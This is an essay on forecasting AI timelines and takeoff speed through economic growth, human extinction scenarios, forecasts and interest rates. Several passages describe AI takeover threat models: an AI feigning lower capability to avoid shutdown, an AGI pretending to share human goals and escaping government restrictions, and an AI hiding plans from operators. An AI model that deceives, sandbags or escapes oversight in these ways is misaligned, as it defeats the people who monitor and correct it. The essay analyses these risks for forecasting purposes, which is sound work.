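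*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the dispute over whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies. Those who expect slow adoption point to regulatory approval, legal liability, the need to reorganise companies and the shortage of infrastructure. They also think sign-up numbers for AI products are misleading, because what matters is how deeply firms build AI into their work. Those who expect fast adoption reply that highly capable AI, unlike steam engines, could speed up its own integration. Both sides can explain why AI has spread quickly but had little effect on the economy as a whole.

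Christiano expects companies to adopt AI quickly. Kokotajlo recounts in a later comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that Christiano told him AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products. Companies could then deploy an AI system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better system exists. In the example above, this would cut the firms' delay from five years to two and reverse the order of events. Kokotajlo found the point helpful, but it did not change his position much.

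Much of the disagreement about delay between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is over regulation. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, so AI that designed vaccines in an hour would change little. In one of his examples, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after the world ended. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

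Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before an AI catastrophe, though perhaps too late to help. Such growth would be a striking warning, but the usual definition of transformative AI requires 30% a year. So even if Christiano was right, growth might not reach 30% until after the catastrophe.

AI systems themselves could lengthen the delay. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity but needs another year of improvement before it can build a weapon to do so. If it expects people to shut it down once they know how capable it is, its best strategy is to pretend to be less intelligent until then. The economy would then grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities would allow.

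After human extinction, an AI would still have to build things, though it wouldn't have to wait for permits, worry about liability or retrain staff. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* reports that a new factory in China can take as little as six to nine months to build, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries it takes more than two years. Unless the AI had a much faster way of making things, such as the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky expects, it might have to wait most of a year for its first new factories.

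### Working back from growth to AI

Let T again be the year in which AI that can replace human labour arrives, and G the year in which output crosses the growth threshold. If L is the lag between them, then

G = T + L, so T = G − L

Suppose this AI arrives in 2035. If people stay in control, they deploy it widely and output crosses the threshold three years later. If AI systems take over and people die out, the economy collapses and machines need fifteen years to rebuild it and pass the threshold.

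| | Lag | Output crosses the threshold | Arrival of AI implied by a crossing in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay in control | 3 years | 2038 | 2047 |
| People die out | 15 years | 2050 | 2035 |

A forecaster who knew that output would cross the threshold in 2050 would still not know whether AI would arrive in 2035 or 2047. Averaging the two lags, 15 and 3 years, gives nine years and an arrival date of 2041, which is wrong by six years in both cases.

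In practice G is uncertain too. Suppose economic trends point to 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, and the two lags are equally likely, which gives the lag a standard deviation of six years. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for T is

√(10² + 6²) ≈ 11.7 years

The lag adds modest uncertainty here because the trend forecast was already vague. It would add much more if the lag after extinction could be anywhere from one to fifty years.

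The lag also means that the median date for fast growth can mislead anyone who uses it to measure urgency. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI will arrive in 2035 and gives a 40% chance that people die out. The median date for fast growth is then 2038. If new evidence raises the chance of extinction to 60%, the median moves twelve years later, to 2050, even though the outlook is worse and AI arrives no later.

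The lag could instead be shorter without people. If an AI transformed the solar system within days, as in the case Yudkowsky considered, fast growth would follow a takeover almost immediately, whereas regulators might have delayed it for a decade if people had stayed in charge. A higher risk of extinction would then make the median date earlier. A forecaster who doesn't know which lag is longer can't tell whether that risk should make the date earlier or later.

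Knowing T would not reveal the point of no return either. People could lose their influence before T, to AI that is good at persuasion but cannot do most jobs, or decades after T if they manage the transition well. Kokotajlo compares using economic trends to predict AI with extrapolating global temperatures to predict fossil fuel use. Temperature depends on fossil fuel use, but studying power stations would be a better way to predict how much coal people will burn.

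### Barnett's forecast

In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, Barnett's most likely single year for the crossing was around 2035, about twelve years before the median of 2047. Part of the difference came from the 15% chance Barnett gave to being "fundamentally wrong about all of this stuff". Without that and the other possible delays, Barnett would have bet weakly on a date before 2039. Barnett expected the danger from AI to come well before the growth, but gave no date for the danger.

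A reader replied that regulation would delay growth much more than it delayed the risk. The reader expected governments to find it easier to stop AI from replacing workers than to slow the development of dangerous AI, so an AI catastrophe might happen while people still did most of the work. Barnett was thinking more of taxes or limits on the chips used to train AI, which would delay both growth and the risk, and gave more than a 10% chance to controls so strict that they cut the effective computing power available to the largest developers by over 99%. Another reader doubted that a tax would achieve much, because if effective computing power more than doubled every year, even a worldwide 100% tax would delay AI by only a few months.

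The kind of regulation matters when someone uses the 2047 date to judge the danger. Suppose regulation delays fast growth by seven years. The growth forecast would be the same whether the government limited chips or banned AI from most workplaces. Limiting chips might also delay dangerous AI by seven years, but a workplace ban would not delay it, so the gap between dangerous AI and fast growth would be seven years longer.

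Barnett's date for 30% growth has changed little since. In a 2025 discussion with Erdil, Barnett expected American growth to exceed 5% within about 10 to 15 years and put the median for 30% growth about 20 years away, around 2045. The median was that late partly because Barnett gave only a 70 to 80% chance that human-level AI would lead to 30% growth at all. Erdil thought that even 5% growth was 30 to 35 years away.

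### Recovery from a collapse

If people die out before machines have replaced them, output will probably fall before it grows. Suppose a fraction r of the old output remains and then grows at a rate g each year. The time it takes to regain the old peak is

ln(1/r) / ln(1 + g) years

| Fall in output | Years to regain the peak at 30% a year | Years to regain the peak if output doubles every year |
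|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 17.6 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 26.3 | 10.0 |

The previous-peak rule adds a little more time, because output has to exceed the old record by more than 30% in a single year. After a 90% fall, an economy that doubles every year goes from 10% of its old peak to 20%, 40%, 80% and 160%, so it meets the condition in the fourth year. If it grows at just over 30% a year instead, output is only about 6% above the old peak after nine years, and it meets the condition in the tenth.

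Output could fall sharply even if every factory survived. People consume 68% of US GDP, according to Korinek's figures. If machines had no use for those goods and could not convert the factories at once, output valued at the last human prices would fall by about two thirds. It would then take 4.3 years to regain its peak if it grew 30% a year, or 1.6 years if it doubled annually. At the AI's own valuations, output might not fall at all, so the delay depends partly on whose prices the forecaster uses.

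These figures assume that growth starts immediately after the collapse. If the machines first spent five years repairing power lines and learning to make their own spare parts, every figure in the table would rise by five years.

Robot production gives a rough idea of how fast the recovery could be. Epoch AI estimates that a wartime-like surge in demand could double the output of well-established types of robot every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, making up for a 90% fall in output would take 3.3 doublings, or about three to four and a half years. Making up for a 99.9% fall would take ten doublings, or about 8 to 13 years. But these estimates are based on factories with human workers and suppliers, whom a machine economy would have to replace.

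A lag of ten or twenty years after extinction is therefore plausible, even if the machines pursue growth and are good at producing it. For the lag to be only one or two years, machines must either have taken over most production before extinction or be able to build things much faster than any existing industry can.

### Which decisions depend on which date

Anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to know when the point of no return will come. Kokotajlo explains this in terms of careers, because a long-term plan is a bad idea if its results come too late. Suppose a student starts a doctorate in 2027 and expects to do useful safety research between 2035 and 2045. The plan seems fine if the student looks only at a forecast of 30% growth in 2050, but all of the research will be too late if the point of no return comes in 2034. Governments face the same problem in deciding when to pass safety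 laws or negotiate a treaty.

One reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gave about an 80% chance that language models would not push annual GDP growth above 20% within ten years, but also about an 80% chance that AI persuasion would become a serious problem in that time. The reader therefore chose to work on making language models truthful, without waiting for growth to speed up.

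For decisions like these, forecasters can use milestones in what AI can do. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company could reach it while the rest of the economy had hardly changed, and perhaps while there was still time to act.

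Other decisions do depend on when growth speeds up. Pension funds need to know what their investments will earn, electricity companies how many power stations to build, and governments how much tax they will collect. But these plans matter only if people survive, so planners need to know when growth will speed up in the cases where people are still alive. In the example with the two lags, that date is 2038, whether the chance of extinction is 40% or 60%. The overall median of 2050 would mislead a pension fund, because a boom at that date would come after all its members had died.

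## What eventual growth says about the size and speed of the transition

People use economic growth to judge when the transition to advanced AI will happen, how large it will be, and how fast it will go. Size here means how far output ends up above today's level, and speed means how quickly growth rises from about 3% a year to something much higher.

The argument that fast growth would come even after human extinction supports expecting a large transition, if its premises hold. Crossing the threshold guarantees only one year in which output exceeds its previous record by more than 30%. But an economy in which machines build machines could keep growing until it ran short of some input, and sunlight supplies more than 5,000 times as much energy as people use. An eventual thousandfold increase in output is therefore plausible.

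The argument does not establish how fast the transition would be. Output takes about 234 years to grow a thousandfold at 3% a year, 26 years at 30% and 5 years at 300%. Even knowing the peak growth rate would not be enough to determine the speed, because growth could reach that peak over a century or within a year.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling (average growth of 19% a year) before its first one-year doubling begins. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

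Suppose output grows twentyfold in ten years, either smoothly or in a sudden jump.

| Year | Output with a smooth rise | Output with a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 106 |
| 4 | 143 | 113 |
| 6 | 229 | 119 |
| 8 | 514 | 127 |
| 9 | 925 | 507 |
| 10 | 2,027 | 2,027 |

In the smooth case, growth increases every year, from 4% in the first to 119% in the tenth. Output doubles between years 2 and 6, well before it first doubles in a single year, so takeoff is slow. In the other case, growth stays at 3% for eight years and then jumps to 300%. Output rises by only 13% in the four years before the jump, so takeoff is fast, although the transition is the same size in both cases.

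The slow takeoff also passes 30% growth earlier, in year 6 instead of year 9. Christiano describes slow takeoff this way, as the view that AI will have a larger effect sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous in their exchange because it compares the two views as if superintelligence arrived at the same time in both, whereas people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from today.

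In a fast takeoff, world output would double without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The research group AI Impacts looked for past doublings of this kind and found them only in prehistory, between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output estimates for those periods are poor.

The pattern could break even if AI improved smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and notes that the AI part may be too small to matter until shortly before it dominates. Suppose everything else grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, it is about as large as the rest when the first one-year doubling begins, and total output has grown about 2.2-fold in the previous four years, so takeoff is only just slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, it is only half as large as the rest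 when that doubling begins, and total output has grown by about two thirds in the previous four years. Takeoff is fast in this case, even though the AI part has grown at a constant rate.

Forecasters are divided. In 2025, the 221 forecasts on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) put the chance of a slow takeoff at 57%. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked only whether a four-year doubling would happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%.

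### If people disappear before the doublings are complete

If people die out after a four-year doubling of output but before any one-year doubling, Christiano's test sensibly classifies the takeoff as slow, because people had years of extraordinary growth as a warning. The classification is the same whether the machines then double output in one year or in ten.

The test works badly if people die out while growth is still 3%, because growth gave them no warning whether takeoff later counts as slow or fast. Suppose output falls from 100 to 10 after they die out. If the machines then expand output by 40% a year for a decade or so before speeding up, it nearly quadruples every four years, and takeoff counts as slow. If they double output every year from the start, takeoff counts as fast.

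Even if we excluded the recovery, as the previous-peak rule does, takeoff would still count as slow despite everyone having died before it began. At 40% growth a year, the machine economy would regain the old peak in about seven years and then double within the next four. Yudkowsky wanted a similar exclusion when Christiano suggested 10% growth as an early sign of transformation, because he did not want to count a rebound from a pandemic.

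The choice of prices can also change whether takeoff counts as fast. If output triples in the year of extinction when measured at the AI's valuations, it has doubled within a year and takeoff is fast. If output falls when measured at human prices, the classification depends on what the machines do later.

The test would be more useful to people if its criterion were whether a four-year doubling of output finishes before they lose control. Output after extinction could not then affect the result.

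### Kokotajlo's five features

Kokotajlo thinks growth is a poor measure of takeoff speed even while people are alive. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he proposes judging speed by five features of the period before AI first threatens to bring about a point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that:

- smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one (warning shots)
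- the AI systems differ from one another, and are not all adapted copies of one model
- many more people are seriously worried about the risk
- many projects are making progress, so that no small group is far ahead
- the world has become strange, with new technologies overturning people's strategic expectations.

He admits that these features do not give a precise test, but he would rather sharpen a definition of what matters than use a precise definition of something else. He describes two scenarios in which his definition and Christiano's give different answers.

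In one scenario, takeoff is slow but growth is sudden. New technologies take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable, several have failed in alarming ways, and everyone is worried. Then a developer builds an AGI that only pretends to share human goals. It can neutralise its opponents much faster than companies can install robots and self-driving cars, so people lose control while growth is still 3%. Research accelerates soon afterwards. By the time the older inventions are in wide use, the AI has swarms of microscopic robots, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between.

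In the other scenario, takeoff is fast but growth is gradual. A government and a leading technology company together take over all the country's major computing centres and use them to build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it soon outwits its opponents. At that price it cannot replace most workers. It may also have won over the government by agreeing to restrictions, which it now needs time to escape. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, long after people have lost control.

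Kokotajlo expects his features to correlate with a slow takeoff on Christiano's test, though not very reliably. He argues that even if AI developed the skills for speeding up the economy and for taking control at the same time, growth would come too late to be informative, because takeoff would probably be sudden.

The five features have no common scale, so it is hard to rank a world with many warning shots and one dominant project against a world with many rival projects and no warnings. Growth at least gives a way to rank them, and it can be noticeable below the usual threshold. Kokotajlo later explained that by accelerating growth he meant rates of roughly 9% a year or more, at which output doubles in about eight years.

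### Output as a barometer

Christiano chose output because faster growth is a simple example of the many effects he expects from powerful AI. He considers it a good indicator of the others, including large military advantages. He expects AI that can produce, say, 50% growth to come years before AI that can produce 100%, mainly because developers usually build a worse version of something first, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI should have almost as much impact.

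He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. If one system could reach overwhelming power in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first. He also expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by then, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer. In his scenario, Google and its peers make up 10 to 20% of the American economy.

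Yudkowsky replied that small improvements can have sudden effects. The reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of a plan from its operators has reason to wait, while one that can hide all of it has reason to act.

He objects to output in particular because regulation may keep AI out of the economy until very late. Governments already forbid some of the simplest ways to raise output, such as opening borders to workers and building many more houses, and he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. He thought cleverness succeeds in the economy only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. His example was that a slightly better version of the banned digital currency e-gold would have been useless, so somebody had to invent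 Bitcoin. He thought an AI able to transform the economy quickly in spite of officials would already be dangerous enough to end the world if its developers had failed to align it.

Regulation would keep world growth low only if it were strict almost everywhere. If places with a tenth of the world economy allowed AI and their output doubled every year, while output elsewhere grew by 3% a year, world output would grow about 2.6-fold in four years. Yudkowsky thought near-universal restrictions were realistic, since the whole developed world rejects open borders without having coordinated to do so, whereas Christiano expected exceptions. But if an AI could seize power two years after it became economically useful, even very permissive countries might not raise world output much before then.

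According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, weak growth is poor evidence that AI will improve suddenly. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* argues that someone persuaded that AI will have little economic effect should move from expecting a slow takeoff with economic consequences to expecting a slow takeoff without them. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* adds that rules against using AI in housing or medicine would probably not stop researchers from using it for AI safety. People could then have years of help from powerful AI that never appears in GDP.

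Growth after extinction would be misleading for the same reason. Suppose AI improves gradually for twenty years while regulators keep growth at 3%, and the AI then kills everyone. It would no longer need permission to build, so output could jump as soon as it had the factories. A forecaster who looked only at output would infer a fast takeoff, even though the AI's abilities had risen slowly and only the end of regulation was sudden.

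### Measures that do not depend on human buyers

Measuring energy use instead of GDP avoids the problem of whose prices to use. According to figures published by the website Resilience, the world used 601 exajoules of primary energy in 2025, the first year above 600. Exceeding that record by 30% would take about 780 exajoules in a year, and doubling it about 1,200. But energy use would also collapse if people died out, because nobody would heat homes or drive to work, so we again couldn't use doublings during the recovery to tell how much warning people had.

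Computing capacity might fall less, since AI systems would need it. But it would require a different test, because the world's stock of computing power has already doubled within four years many times. Hardware alone is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. In the comments on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a reader estimates that the language model GPT-4 was trained with about a hundred times as much computing as its predecessor, GPT-3. The author replies that the increase was plausibly closer to a thousandfold once better algorithms are included.

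Davidson measures abilities more directly. He defines the length of takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in a fixed year. AI could "readily" do a task if firms could profitably hand the task over to it within a year, whether or not they actually do, so a ban on using AI at work would not by itself make takeoff look slower.

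In 2023, Davidson gave even odds that this interval would be shorter than three years, and a one in four chance that it would be shorter than one, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He expected the economic effects to follow a different timetable. If people keep control, AI might take about ten years to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing more than 95%, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers and caution about handing over decisions. If AI systems are misaligned, their impact could grow faster than their abilities, since they could suddenly start to ignore human decisions about where to use them.

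Davidson also gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. That is about 3% of world output, so growth could look ordinary until then. He kept the chance this low because he expected AI to be capable of more than 60% of cognitive tasks by that point, while $3 trillion corresponds to about 6% of them.

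The measure also has weaknesses. Judging what AI "could readily" do is harder than measuring electricity use, and the last few tasks may matter little for safety. The reader who compared GPT-4 with GPT-3 also notes that automating AI research is different from automating the whole economy, and finds it quite plausible that superintelligence will arrive before AI has automated everything. Davidson's version for this case counts only AI research tasks. It gives a longer takeoff, with a 30% chance that it takes less than three years, because he expects automation to begin earlier in that field.

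Cognitive tasks also leave out physical work. The compute framework used Davidson's model to estimate when world growth would exceed 30%, and got a median of about 2032. It then added roughly four years because robots were still unimpressive.

Davidson's interval would remain well defined if people died out partway through it, because its task weights come from an economy that already existed. Suppose AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2032, and people died out in 2031. Takeoff would have lasted two years, even if the machines took until 2050 to bring output back to its old peak.

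## What can be learned now from forecasts, interest rates and growth statistics

Nobody can observe what machines would produce after human extinction, so forecasters have to rely on evidence from before it, whichever measure of takeoff they prefer. Much of this evidence consists of people's expectations, which they reveal in surveys, on forecasting sites and in the interest rates at which they lend. To interpret these expectations, a forecaster has to know what people assume would happen to their answers, or their money, if everyone died.

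### How growth forecasts treat extinction

People who write questions about growth seldom have a machine economy in mind. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and several other groups about American growth up to 2050. It told respondents to enter −100% if they thought the question would become invalid, "for example, if human economic activity ceases". Extinction would therefore be recorded as a total loss of GDP, however much machines produced afterwards. The survey also told respondents to enter an unemployment rate of 0% if nobody was working or looking for work, which would be the case after extinction.

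The choice of rule can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that humans go extinct before 2045, and that if they survive, annual growth in the late 2040s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10%.

| How the forecaster treats extinction | Median growth forecast |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 5.0% |
| Enters −100% | 2.9% |
| Assumes that machines would expand output by more than 30% a year | 7.1% |

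The forecaster believes the same things about the future in every row.

The rule probably made little difference to the survey's results. Anyone who saw at least a 10% chance that human economic activity would end should have entered −100% as their 10th percentile, the rate they thought growth had a 90% chance of exceeding. Even when respondents assumed very rapid AI progress, the median 10th percentile for the late 2040s was 1% among economists and 2.3% among AI experts. At least half of each group must have seen less than a 10% chance of that outcome or ignored the rule.

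The main problem on forecasting sites is the weak incentive described earlier. Traders who care about their winnings have reason to consider only futures in which they are alive. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* uses the previous-peak rule. Undated copies of the market show a 45% chance of crossing the 30% threshold before 2043, and the version for 2035 showed 25%.

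Suppose a trader puts the chance that output crosses the threshold by 2043 at 45% if people survive, and also sees a 20% chance that people die out before then, before any fast growth. The chance that people see the crossing is then 80% of 45%, or 36%. If machines were certain to cross the threshold by 2043 after extinction, the chance of a crossing with or without people would be 36% plus 20%, or 56%. A forecaster who reads 45% off the site does not know which of these three probabilities the traders were estimating.

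The same difficulty affects forecasts of the lag between AI and growth. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), 63 forecasters predicted when world GDP will first exceed every earlier year by 25%, relative to AGI's arrival. The median was about four years after AGI, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 1.5 years before it to 15 years after. Forecasting closes in 2050 and the question resolves in 2200, but neither date matters to someone who dies soon after AGI arrives. The median is therefore best read as the lag if humanity survives.

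Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) lists a related question, on which 162 forecasters gave a median date of December 2040 for transformative AI. Adding four years gives early 2045, about when Barnett expected 30% growth. This date is rough because medians do not add exactly and AGI is not the same as transformative AI. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if all these forecasters were setting extinction aside.

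Forecasters agree much less on whether AI will produce fast growth at all. Barnett wrote a question about the chance of 30% growth in the fifteen years after human-level AI. In a later count, the median answer was 59%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 75%.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026, before most of 2026's progress in AI. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They forecast growth overall, and then for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI's abilities by the end of 2030.

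In the rapid scenario, AI systems compress years of research into months or days, and no freelance programmer can outperform them. Robots can wash dishes and fix plumbing in any home and do every kind of factory work. This is close to AI that can replace human labour, although the scenario describes what AI could do, not how widely people use it. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall | Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid progress | Range after rapid progress (10th to 90th percentile) |
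|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The typical respondent in every group thought there was less than a 10% chance of growth reaching 10% a year, a third of the usual threshold. Some experts forecast much faster growth.

Economists most often explained their low forecasts by pointing to how long earlier technologies, such as electricity, took to spread. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. Some treated existential risk as another possible drag on GDP. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

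If the economists are right, the first premise of the argument for growth after extinction is doubtful, or at least needs to allow for a lag of about nineteen years or more. But 3.5% growth is hard to reconcile with the growth models described earlier, in which output grows as fast as the economy can build machines. Regulation and slow adoption could hold growth down for a while, but they would have to be very persistent to do so for nearly two decades.

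In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) suspects that respondents did not fully absorb the rapid scenario before forecasting its effects. He adds that most economists have not thought much about AI and growth, so they are not experts on it the way climate scientists are on warming. A reader of his essay points out that small changes in wording can alter survey results, in one case by a factor of 750,000. The 3.5% figure was 4.0% before Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, whom their sample under-represented.

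GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, is at the other extreme. In GATE, more computing power automates more work, automation raises output, and the economy spends part of the extra output on more computing power. With the default settings, growth reaches about 30% a year within two decades. The model's investors put trillions of dollars into chips and factories before AI has produced much of value, because they expect large returns.

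Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE has no regulation and no innovation outside AI, and that its results are sensitive to uncertain inputs. GATE also has in effect only one consumer good, so people cannot shift their spending towards things that are hard to produce more efficiently, as they do in Trammell's example. The model does not include any chance that people lose control of AI or die.

The gap between 3.5% and 30% therefore comes from obstacles that economists expect and GATE omits. Extinction explains little of it, since GATE leaves extinction out and most of the survey's respondents seem to have thought it unlikely. Several of the obstacles, such as regulation, would disappear along with people, and GATE's assumption of a single consumer good would be accurate for an AI that wanted only paperclips. GATE may describe an economy without people better than it describes ours, if the machines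 inherit working factories and power stations.

### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

Vasco Grilo, a reader who replied to Schubert, offers to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. Someone who expects everyone to die has no use for winnings paid afterwards, so the bet makes sense only if Grilo pays first and is repaid with a profit if people survive. Such a bet is a loan, and the profit is interest. If many people expected extinction, they would want such loans and few would want to lend, so interest rates would rise.

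Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, make this argument about the whole economy and extend it to fast growth. People who expect to be much richer later also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore rise if people expect either abundance or extinction.

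The standard formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the chance each year that everyone dies, and g is the growth of consumption per person if they survive. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

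The rule follows from the fact that lending a dollar means consuming a dollar less today and 1 + r dollars more next year. The lender discounts next year's dollars for impatience, for being richer by then, and for the chance of being dead, so the interest rate has to make up for all three.

Suppose impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1 and people expect 2% growth with no risk of extinction. The real interest rate is then 3%. If they expected 30% growth instead, it would be about 31%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% risk of extinction each year, it would be about 8%.

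Growth after extinction appears nowhere in the formula. The g in it is what people expect to gain if they live, and δ is the chance that they don't. Consider a thirty-year loan, with γ equal to 1, and suppose lenders learn that there is a 20% chance of one of these events before the borrower repays:

| What might happen | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| People become ten times as rich as they would otherwise have been | 0.66 percentage points |
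| People die out, and so does the economy | 0.74 percentage points |
| People die out, and machines build an economy a thousand times larger | 0.74 percentage points |

The first two rows are almost the same because a dollar is worth a tenth as much to people who are ten times richer and nothing to people who are dead. The last two are identical because human lenders lose everything in both. Interest rates could in principle help forecast an AI that kills everyone, but not whether it would go on to build anything.

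AI systems with savings of their own would be an exception. An AI that expected to survive and to consume far more after a takeover would be reluctant to lend today, for the same reason as a person who expected to be rich. Interest rates would partly reflect the growth these systems expected if they owned much of the world's wealth, but at present people own it.

Chow and colleagues call AI aligned and transformative if it causes world GDP to grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned if it causes human extinction. An AI that caused extinction and then growth above 30% would count as unaligned, so they do not need to consider growth produced by machines after extinction.

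### What interest rates have shown so far

In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at maturities of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or financial markets were badly wrong.

In a later paper, Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates follow expected growth. They measured real rates directly, using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The data came from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, starting as early as 1985 and running to 2022. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years also tended to be higher. These periods overlap heavily, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts. Chow and colleagues found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries,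 and using the arrival of important patents as a source of good news about growth.

The evidence linking expected growth to interest rates covers only long-term rates, because the relationship reverses in the short run, when high rates slow the economy. It supports the link for ordinary changes in growth of a percentage point or two. No country in the data expected growth anywhere near 30%, so applying the result to transformative AI is a large extrapolation.

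Even if the theory is right, moderate fears would be hard to detect in interest rates. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. If every investor expected a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, the thirty-year rate would rise by only about 0.35 percentage points. Long-term rates can move that much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. Low rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect extinction or explosive growth, but investors may still consider either possible.

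Interest rates could rise even if no lender expected 30% growth or human extinction. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, expect the building of data centres to push rates up as it absorbs more electricity, skilled labour and capital. A rise could therefore reflect heavy borrowing by AI companies rather than a change in investors' expectations.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory itself because "economic growth" is not really one thing. The formula assumes that richer people care less about an extra dollar, which is plausible if they just have more of the same goods. But if AI leads to a treatment that adds thirty years of healthy life, people may want to save for it now, because a dollar will later buy something it cannot buy today, and rates could then fall. Chow and colleagues consider new goods in an extension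 of their model, but the size of the effect depends on goods that nobody can yet describe.

People might also save to be richer than others when AI arrives, if wealth at that moment determined who controlled AI afterwards. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) studies this kind of saving and concludes that it makes interest rates diverge from the returns on productive capital. The simple formula would then no longer describe how people save.

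The remaining possibility is that the market is wrong. Traders normally correct a mispriced bond because they profit when other investors come to agree with them. A trader who foresees explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds and profit when rates rise, but one who foresees extinction can profit from that bet only if other investors become frightened before it happens. Otherwise the only way to gain is to borrow and spend beforehand, and few banks will lend an ordinary person a large unsecured sum for thirty years. Markets are therefore likely to price in extinction more slowly than growth.

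Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates. Chow and colleagues note that aligned AI might raise company profits while unaligned AI would destroy them, so the two expectations push share prices in opposite directions. Even aligned AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which would reduce what future profits are worth today.

### AI in the growth statistics

Karger and colleagues put average American growth at 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing rose almost sixfold over the last two of those years. They calculated how many hours of chip time the electricity used by AI data centres could power, and valued those hours at what companies pay to rent the chips. A separate estimate from worldwide chip sales gave broadly consistent results.

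| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

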